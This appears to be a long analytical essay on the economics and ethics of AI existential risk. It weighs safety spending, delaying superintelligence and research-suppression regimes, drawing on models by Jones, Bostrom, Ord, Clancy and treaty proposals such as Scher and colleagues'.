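In the 2025 study, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway and estimates how much to spend on reducing the danger. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, compared with GDP of about $85,000 per person. Jones concludes that spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the money reduces the risk.

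Jones cites the response to Covid-19 as a precedent, which cost 4 per cent of GDP to counter a 0.3 per cent risk of death. It shows that a country can bear such a cost, but it only weakly supports a value of $10 million per life. Four per cent of GDP is $3,400 per person, so if the response had removed the risk entirely, each life saved would have cost about $1.1 million. Jones also acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that few people think the response was the best one possible.

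The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1 per cent for δ, the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent of GDP.

The full model allows for diminishing returns to safety spending. In the central case, the risk is 1 per cent and arrives after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

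| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

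In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero. As an approximation, spending is not worthwhile if

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of removing the avoidable risk, in years of income. In the central case, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If safety spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount would be nothing. Jones chose the range for ξ without data on what safety research achieves, so the simulations show how the answer depends on that number but can't show what the number is.

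### Countries that leave the cost to others

Governments spend far less on other threats to humanity. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examined asteroid defence, which resembles AI safety because one country's spending protects everyone. The United States spent up to about $3 billion on it over a decade. Chevalier roughly estimates that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population in the following ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's study. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend hardly anything.

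One explanation is that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge. People may also regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, in which case the value of a statistical life is the wrong starting point. Chevalier also suspects that countries leave the cost to others. The condition for zero spending shows why they might. A country with American incomes but a third of the population would have a ξ about a third as large, because the same share of its GDP would buy a third as much safety research. In the central case, ξ would fall from 3 to 1. An even smaller country would do best to spend nothing on its own, even though each of its citizens has as much to lose as an American.

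Chevalier warns that if one country slows AI down by restricting its companies, other countries may take more risks, especially poorer ones with more to gain from growth. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, because each may think that holding back alone would leave the danger the same or make it worse. Gilson reports that Jones has suggested international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, and a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

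### Paying for safety or giving up progress

The economist Joshua Gans objects that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development sharply. If so, a society cannot buy safety with 5 per cent of GDP and still get the technology on time. It has to give up some progress, and that loss may be much larger than 5 per cent of GDP.

In Jones's second model, with a γ of 2, delaying a safe AI that brings 10 per cent growth by one year costs each person about 0.65 years of present consumption, or $26,000. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the cost rises to 2.9 years of consumption, or about $118,000. By comparison, spending 5 per cent of GDP on safety costs about $4,250 per person a year. If the risk of extinction would otherwise be 2 per cent, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about 0.16 percentage points when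 the AI would only raise growth, or 0.6 points when it would also halve the death rate. Delay would cost much less if the AI's benefits were more ordinary.

Houlden studied pauses directly, assuming that AI would raise growth to 30 per cent and that a six-month pause would lower the yearly risk from AI from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause improved welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 per cent. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27 per cent.

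For longer pauses, Houlden assumed the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 5-year pause lowers the risk from 1 to about 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 per cent. The original results suggested that a pause of any length was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which sometimes returned an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is also worthwhile in some cases where the original results suggested it was not.

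Both calculations assume that AI becomes safer during the pause. Houlden thinks that waiting alone is unlikely to make it safer and that a pause should come with investment in safety research. Society would then have to pay for the research as well as give up the progress.

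## Delaying superintelligence: people alive now and future generations

How much risk is worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI also depends on whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. The longtermist view also counts the welfare of people who will exist only if humanity survives. Estimates of the value lost by delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, differ greatly between the two views.

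### Ten trillion possible lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other star systems, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it. The Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. If each life lasted about a century, every century of delay would lose 10^23 possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. The figure rises to about 10^29 a second if computers could simulate people, because one star's energy might power 10^25 human minds.

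Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favor the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If that future would last a billion years, a delay of d years loses d / 1,000,000,000 of its value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 of its value, which equals the loss from a delay of 10 million years.

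The calculation depends on giving full weight to lives in the distant future. Bostrom says some discounting would not change the conclusion, but a constant discount rate of 1 per cent would reduce the 10 million years to about one year. The comparison also leaves out the risk of extinction during the wait. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year from other causes, and advanced technology would remove that risk, a ten-year wait would cancel the one-percentage-point gain.

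Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see other stars settled, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. On this view, preventing it would be very important, but not overwhelmingly more so than reducing poverty or disease. However, new medicine might keep some people alive long enough to share in that future, and Bostrom thinks a probability below 1 per cent would be overconfident. These people could gain enormously, but only if the medicine arrives before they die. Someone who holds this view therefore has a much stronger reason to want speed, and has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

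Future people mostly do not count in the person-affecting calculation. Changing the pace of technology changes who has children and when, so different people are born. None of them can be worse off than they would have been without that change, because without it they would not have existed.

### When faster progress has lasting value

Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, asks what happens if science, technology, institutions and everything else that shapes the quality of life jump ahead by a year. The answer depends on how humanity ends. As a simple example, suppose that humanity has ten years left and that the quality of life rises by one point a year:

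| | Quality of life each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 to 10 | 55 |
| Progress jumps ahead, and the end date stays fixed | 2 to 11 | 65 |
| Progress jumps ahead, and the end comes a year sooner | 2 to 10 | 54 |

An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on the same date however fast people made discoveries. If such an event ends humanity, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's standard of living with one at a much higher standard. But if people eventually invent a weapon that destroys them, faster progress also brings that invention forward. Humanity then reaches the better years sooner but exists for one year less.

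If all progress is delayed by a year, humanity loses one of its best years if its end date is fixed, but gains a year like the present one if the end is delayed too. The losses in *Astronomical Waste* belong to the first case, because delaying progress doesn't delay when the stars burn out.

Ord does not argue that progress is bad, and he describes one way the usual case for advancing it could still hold. If the final years would be ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress is worthwhile on average as long as there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humanity's end date is fixed. The argument that progress protects humanity from natural disasters is weaker, since the fossil record suggests that these have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction in a century. Ord thinks that speeding up only some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, could do good even if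 speeding up everything does not.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of humanity's whole future as the area under a curve. People alive today could benefit from faster progress even if it shortened that future, because their own years would be better and a later generation would lose the year at its end.

### A life expectancy of 1,400 years

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the question from a person-affecting perspective and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. If superintelligence would stop all these deaths as soon as it arrived, each month of delay would result in about 5 million more deaths.

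In the simplest model, people today can expect to live another 40 years. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, for the rest of their lives. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, launching now raises life expectancy when

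(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97.1 per cent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400.

The result changes greatly under other assumptions. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 expected years are worth only 33 years today, compared with 18 for the 40 years that people would have anyway. Extra years may also matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. To allow for this, Bostrom raises the number of years to a power of about 0.74, a typical value from health economics. The table applies these formulas to a choice between launching now and never launching:

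| Assumptions | Risk at which the two choices are equal |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, no discounting | 97% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 99% |
| 60 years of life, no discounting | 33% |
| 1,400 years of life, 3% discount rate | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with extra years also worth less | 61% |
| 60 years of life, 3% discount rate | 15% |

The case for taking very high risks therefore depends mostly on assuming extremely long lives and counting the distant years without discounting them. Longer lives also raised the acceptable risk sharply in Jones's economic model.

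### How long to wait for safer AI

Launching immediately and never launching are not the only choices. Safety research may reduce the risk while people wait, although some of them will die before the launch. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. Without discounting, and with life equally good before and after, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

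(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent gets there in about eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years. The table gives more examples from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate, life twice as good, extra years worth less |
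|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 32 years |

The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and less useful if it is very slow.

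The model probably overstates the loss from waiting, even for existing people. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average life expectancy, but it implies that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 0.8 per cent a year, because most people alive today will not die for decades. With that rate in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, instead of 18.6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

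### A short pause late in development

Safety research may also advance much faster once researchers can study the system they intend to launch. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent a year after that.

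If such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, the best pause after it exists is 9 months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent. The risk at launch would still be about 9 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. Using the actual death rate would lengthen the 9-month pause only to about 1.3 years, because safety progress in the model slows sharply at that point.

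Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his view, developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then be ready to pause before using the system widely. During the pause, they should run safety tests and let the results determine when to launch. This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. If the most useful safety work takes decades of basic research, hurrying through the earlier stage would take away time that researchers need.

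Other medical progress would make it less harmful to delay superintelligence. If people expected treatments to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks they might reasonably wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive. Economists value slower ageing at trillions of dollars, but they leave out the extra time it would give people to make AI safe. Bostrom models the effect of such a fall in death rates but does not estimate how likely it is.

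A real pause could also go wrong in ways the models leave out. It could come too early, move the work to less careful countries or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. That might also make it too short, since Bostrom thought at the time of writing that any leader was only a few months ahead.

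### Giving priority to the worst off

Many people would give extra weight to whoever is worst off, which Bostrom argues usually favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people may not survive a delay, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. Poor countries have younger populations, but their people still have somewhat fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The result could change if having already lived a long time counts as good fortune, because young people would then have the stronger claim, and they can wait longer. Bostrom rejects this idea with an example. Two people, aged 10 and 20, will each die at 30 without a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just because the 20-year-old has already lived longer.

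Some people think that a life is complete after about 70 years and that further years add little. On that view, superintelligence offers less and endangers the young more, so the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom suspects that people who think this way are picturing the poor health and loneliness that often come with old age. Many old people value their remaining time highly even in those conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

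### Who would get the longer lives

The models assume that everyone receives rejuvenation as soon as a launch succeeds. Yet Bostrom cites the long trials new medicines need, and the further time they take to reach the whole world, as a reason not to expect AI to cut death rates quickly just before superintelligence. Superintelligence might shorten those stages, but the paper does not model any delay. The 1,400 years is also far more than the average of a little over 90 years that Ashwin and colleagues calculated for a world without ageing-related diseases.

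Access to the treatment matters as much as the length of life it provides. If only 1 per cent of people got it and everyone else lived for another 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40, or about 54 years. The break-even risk would fall from 97 to 25 per cent, and even at 25 per cent, the people without access would face the risk without living any longer.

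Critics found a related problem in a footnote, where the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse in the simple model than the certain death of 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first may be even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

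Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97 per cent. It does not show that a risk that high is acceptable, and the later models add some of what it leaves out. He also thought there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even when the expected results are the same. But the later models still justify launching at very high risk. In one, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, launching is justified once the risk reaches 21 per cent.

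### What people want for their children and for humanity

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the models count how long and how well people live but leave out most of what they want. Many people want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Haggstrom expects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000.

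Bostrom argues that family members' wishes about timing roughly cancel out, since grandparents may accept a delay to superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to speed it up for their grandparents' sake. This works for relatives who are already alive but leaves out any wish for humanity to continue. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. That separation is hard to defend, because existing people hold this wish, and the paper sets out to measure their interests.

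Haggstrom also objects that the paper does not address consent. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom suggests requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could still impose the risk on everyone else, but a vote would show whether people want to take the risk that the model implies they should take.

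### Which lives should count

The case for a person-affecting view starts from the idea that an act is wrong because it is bad for someone. Someone who dies waiting for a treatment is deprived of something, but a person who never exists is not. The view also keeps the claims of 8 billion living people from becoming negligible next to the 10^29 possible lives lost per second of delay. Bostrom thinks it is closer to how governments behave, since they spend much more on present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

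But on this view it is hard to explain what would be wrong if everyone became infertile and the last generation lived happily until it died out. The view would also have allowed earlier generations to risk humanity's survival for a chance at longer lives for themselves, and if they had lost, nobody alive today would have been born.

Longtermists reply that a person's date of birth is no better a reason to ignore them than their place of birth. If future people would be glad to be alive, it seems good for them to exist. The main objection is that counting so many future people can justify almost any sacrifice. A tiny chance of affecting trillions of lives can outweigh guaranteed help for people who are dying now, even though nobody can predict what will happen in a million years.

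Several views lie in between. On one, future people count, but less than existing people. On another, humanity's survival matters because it continues science, art and other shared projects, however many people there are. A person-affecting view can also give weight to survival because existing people want it.

To compare these views, suppose that L is the value of the long lives that a successful launch would give everyone now alive, and F is any additional value of humanity's survival. A year's delay loses about 0.8 per cent of L, because that share of people die while waiting. Cutting the risk of extinction gains a share of both L and F. If the starting risk is low, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than

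0.8 × L / (L + F) percentage points

The last column of the table adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would end:

| Value placed on humanity's survival | Break-even cut in risk, in percentage points | With other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond existing people | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| As much as all their long lives | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Nine times as much | 0.08 | 0.18 |
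| A billion years of future life | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |

The two extremes differ by a factor of millions if waiting is safe, but only by a factor of about nine if it is not. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk of waiting. It finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a launch risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

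Someone unsure which view is right could weight each view's values by the chance that it is correct. The longtermist view would then usually decide the result, even if it had only a small chance of being right, because the values it assigns are so large. Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible it seems. Bostrom described the person-affecting view as one possible group in such a parliament, and said he would not necessarily endorse its conclusions all things considered. Longtermists lose little from a few years' delay, so they could bargain with the other groups for a longer pause by supporting more spending on medicine that keeps people alive during it.

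Deaths caused by delay matter under both longtermist and person-affecting views. A longtermist has no reason to think that someone who dies today matters less than someone born in a thousand years, and accepts deaths from delay only to prevent a greater loss. Under a person-affecting view, extinction also matters because it would kill everyone alive. Among 8 billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, or about 15 months of deaths at the present rate. A delay that neither lowers that risk nor brings some other benefit is a loss under both views.

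## Judging a regime that suppresses dangerous research

Unlike a delay to superintelligence, a suppression regime could be permanent and cover other sciences as well as AI. The best-known proposals differ greatly in how much research they would suppress.

### Surveillance, an AI guardian and a ban on AI research

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Banning nuclear physics would not keep the method secret for long, because dismissed physicists would guess it and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

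Bostrom leaves open whether the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If it does, the general remedy is to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it, rather than to police ideas. In the imagined High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour and an officer decides what to do. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

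This system would stop almost no scientific research. Bostrom thinks that the system, combined with a global authority that could make every country cooperate, would make most further research safe. Stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Bostrom still favours limits on a few especially dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

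Goertzel (2011) suggested in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that an AI could also do the enforcing. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, describes a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers that would prevent the creation of far more intelligent machines, permanently or until people understood how to create them safely. According to *Nanny AI*, it would also block any technology that would hinder it and hand over control to another AI at a set time. How much research the AI would stop depends on what it classifies as a hindrance. It might stop only research on rival AIs, or also work on encryption and computer chips. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have argued that making such an AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making a safe superintelligence. If so, the AI could not give people much more time to solve them.

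Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop AI research directly. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Article VIII* of their draft treaty, published on the book's website, would restrict research that makes the most advanced AI more capable or efficient, as well as research into training AI on ordinary computers, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Under *Article IX*, inspectors could interview researchers, track their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

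*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower version. People could keep using existing AI models, and could develop AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery if the work did not advance general abilities. The agreement would prohibit training a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problems of controlling AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Most scientists could therefore continue their own work, but without the better AI tools that the banned research would have produced.

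### What a regime costs and what it prevents

Suppose that a regime suppresses a share s of each year's progress and lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by Δ. Counting only deaths, it is worthwhile if

Δ > s × v

where v is the value of a year's progress as a share of a lifetime's welfare. Clancy puts v at 0.39 per cent. The calculation treats each death as the loss of one lifetime, so both sides are in the same units. The table compares the necessary cut in risk with the added risk from engineered viruses that Clancy derived from forecasts, 0.0021 per cent a year for superforecasters and 0.0385 per cent for biosecurity experts. The shares of progress are illustrative, since nobody has measured what share any of these proposals would suppress.

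| Progress suppressed | Cut in yearly risk needed, in percentage points | Compared with superforecasters' added risk | Compared with experts' added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | A fifth | A hundredth |
| 2% | 0.008 | Nearly 4 times | A fifth |
| 10% | 0.039 | 18 times | All of it |
| 50% | 0.19 | 92 times | 5 times |

By the superforecasters' figures, removing all of the risk would justify giving up at most 0.5 per cent of progress, so a regime that suppressed 2 per cent would do more harm than good even if it worked perfectly. By the experts' figures, suppressing 2 per cent is worthwhile if it removes a fifth of the risk. Suppressing half of all progress would do more harm than good by either group's figures.

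These thresholds are rough. The necessary cuts double if the average victim would lose half a lifetime and we don't count the children they might have had. Clancy's full models, which allow for the long delay before science brings benefits, would reduce the cuts to about 0.003 points for 2 per cent of progress and 0.07 points for half of progress. Neither change reverses any of the results above.

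The same units can measure the cost of surveillance. In Clancy's model, losing 1 per cent of income for a year reduces that year's welfare by 0.5 per cent, or lifetime welfare by 0.007 per cent. Spending 1 per cent of world GDP on the Panopticon would therefore reduce welfare about as much each year as suppressing 2 per cent of progress, not counting the loss of privacy.

Extinction would also destroy the future. The condition then becomes

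Δ + e × F > s × v

where e is the cut in the yearly risk of extinction and F is the value of humanity's future, measured in lifetimes of the present world population. Suppose that a regime removes half of the danger from engineered viruses. The next table shows how many years of present world welfare the future must be worth to justify it:

| Progress suppressed | Superforecasters' risk | Experts' risk |
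|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,000 years | Worthwhile on deaths alone |
| 50% | 175,000 years | 1,100 years |

If the broader regime removed the whole danger, its thresholds would be about half as high. On the superforecasters' figures, someone who expects humanity to flourish for a million years could then accept even this regime, provided it lowered the risk and did not threaten the future in some other way.

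For AI, the forecast danger is much larger. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. A 20-year ban that halved that chance would remove five percentage points, or 0.25 for each year of the ban. That is more than the 0.19 points a year needed to justify suppressing half of ordinary progress, even if future generations are given no weight. If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent, the same ban would justify suppressing at most 6 or 7 per cent of progress.

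### Can a ban stay narrow?

Von Neumann argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that nobody could ban dangerous technology without stopping much else, because it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". The knowledge needed to improve the climate, for instance, would also help a country use the weather as a weapon.

Von Neumann knew that governments kept military research secret, but he thought this worked for perhaps five years. That is long enough to give an army a head start, but too short for a ban. A ban would also have to apply worldwide, because forbidden techniques would often have military uses and whoever broke the ban would gain an advantage. But an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. He expected people to accept such limits only after the disasters that the limits were meant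 to prevent.

Dangerous research is easier to separate from the rest in some fields than he allowed. If the world gave up laser enrichment, it would lose at most slightly cheaper nuclear power, and countries would find it harder to build bombs secretly. This is harder in virology, because vaccine designers and attackers can use the same findings. Suppose the dangerous work accounts for 2 per cent of progress, but stopping it means also stopping four times as much neighbouring research. The regime then suppresses 10 per cent of progress and has to remove all the danger the experts forecast just to break even.

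In AI, for example, a limit that starts out narrow can spread. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. They would allow people to own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring, and those chips would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. After ten more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 minutes. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible, so they prefer to restrict the research that makes AI more efficient.

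Small differences in the wording of a ban can matter a lot. The treaty text from Yudkowsky and Soares restricts all research into approaches to AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues would restrict such research only where it would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could enforce such limits but takes no position on where the boundary should be. Scientists who cannot tell whether their work is restricted may avoid the whole area, as some American stem cell researchers seem to have done after 2001.

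### Duration, mistakes and substitutes

A longer regime loses more progress but also prevents more harm, so its length does not affect the yearly comparison if the danger stays the same. The losses still add up. Suppressing half of all progress for 50 years loses 25 years of it, worth about 10 per cent of a lifetime's welfare to everyone born later. If defences improve in the meantime, the danger falls, and eventually the regime prevents too little harm to justify the lost progress.

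Those in charge of a regime that suppresses dangerous research might not notice when it also holds back useful work. Economists could measure the American drug lag because Britain had different rules, and they estimated the effect of American limits on stem cell research by comparing American scientists with foreign ones. A worldwide ban would leave no country without the ban to compare against. Bostrom similarly argues that a world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

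A regime that nobody can end may also do more damage to the future than the danger it prevents. Halving the extinction risk from engineered viruses has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of saving humanity over a century by the superforecasters' figures, and about a 1 in 90 chance by the experts'. If permanent stagnation would lose most of the future's value, a regime with an equal chance of causing it would cancel the gain. A fixed end date would reduce that chance, though someone would still have to make the enforcer respect it.

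*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. The version by Scher and colleagues lets officials change which research is banned and lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Some of those conditions, such as a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence are effective, could be hard to meet while much of the relevant research is illegal.

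When officials ban harmless research by mistake, society loses its benefits without lowering the risk. Losing research on defences is worse, because it also raises the risk. Suppose a regime suppresses 2 per cent of progress and prevents attacks that would have added 0.01 points to the yearly risk of death. If slower vaccine development adds 0.004 points back, the remaining cut of 0.006 points no longer makes up for the lost progress.

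An enforcer could offset much of the loss by supplying substitutes for the benefits it suppresses. If it replaces a share r of them, the loss falls to s × (1 − r) × v. A superintelligence that closed half of all research but provided 90 per cent of the lost benefits itself would need to cut the yearly risk by only 0.02 points instead of 0.19. For example, it might provide a finished vaccine but withhold the method for making the virus more contagious. People would then depend on it for their medicine and would struggle to check whether it was withholding more than necessary. A committee of governments could not supply forbidden discoveries in this way, though it could fund safer research on the same problems.

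### When AI does the research

The figure of 0.39 per cent reflects research done by people. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If AI speeds up science generally, each year of suppression will mean a greater loss.

The increase depends on which parts of research become faster. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, but mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory or patients, while a drug has to go through trials. Suppose a company needs four years to discover a drug and six to test it and win approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4, and even instant discovery would leave six. The number of new drugs each year could still rise a great deal if AI found more good candidates and companies had enough patients and money to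 test them.

Two-thirds of the value in Clancy's estimate comes from better health. If AI made a year's income gains ten times as large and left the health gains unchanged, a year of progress would be worth 1.5 per cent of a lifetime. If it multiplied both by ten, the value would be 3.9 per cent:

| Effect of AI on a year's progress | Cut in yearly risk needed to suppress 2% | Cut needed to suppress half |
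|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 points | 0.19 points |
| Ten times the income gains | 0.03 points | 0.76 points |
| Ten times the income and health gains | 0.08 points | 1.9 points |

Tenfold gains in income are a generous assumption, because companies still have to build factories and people have to learn to use new products. Faster research may also bring more danger. If AI multiplied the value of progress and the risk by the same factor, a regime that was worthwhile before would still be worthwhile.

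A narrow ban might sacrifice a smaller share of total progress when AI systems do the research than when people do. A virologist cannot easily become a materials scientist when a government bans virology research, but a company can move its AI systems to another problem. The world would then lose only the difference in value between the banned project and the next best one.

The loss from a ban on AI research could be far larger, because the ban would stop research itself from getting faster. Scientists could keep whatever speed they gain from existing models, but they would lose later improvements and perhaps the treatments for ageing that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. If a successful launch of superintelligence would end deaths from ageing, a year's delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. The 20-year ban in the earlier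 example lowers it by only 0.25 points a year, so it would not benefit them, although it would easily be justified on a longtermist view. Slow clinical trials do not prevent this loss, since a treatment that takes ten years to test still arrives a year later if it is discovered a year later.

Automation would also make a ban harder to enforce. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that few people can currently advance frontier AI, which makes them easier to monitor, but that AI will probably take over some of their work. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. Once ordinary models can do that research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them, and a narrow ban on training would become a much broader regime.

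### The case for a narrow regime, a broad one or none

A narrow regime is easiest to defend when a technology could kill many people and has few other uses. To justify suppressing a thousandth of progress, the regime needs to remove only a fifth of the danger that even the superforecasters expect. It also leaves most defensive research alone, and officials can correct a mistake without rebuilding a whole field. But the regime works only if officials can recognise the dangerous research in advance.

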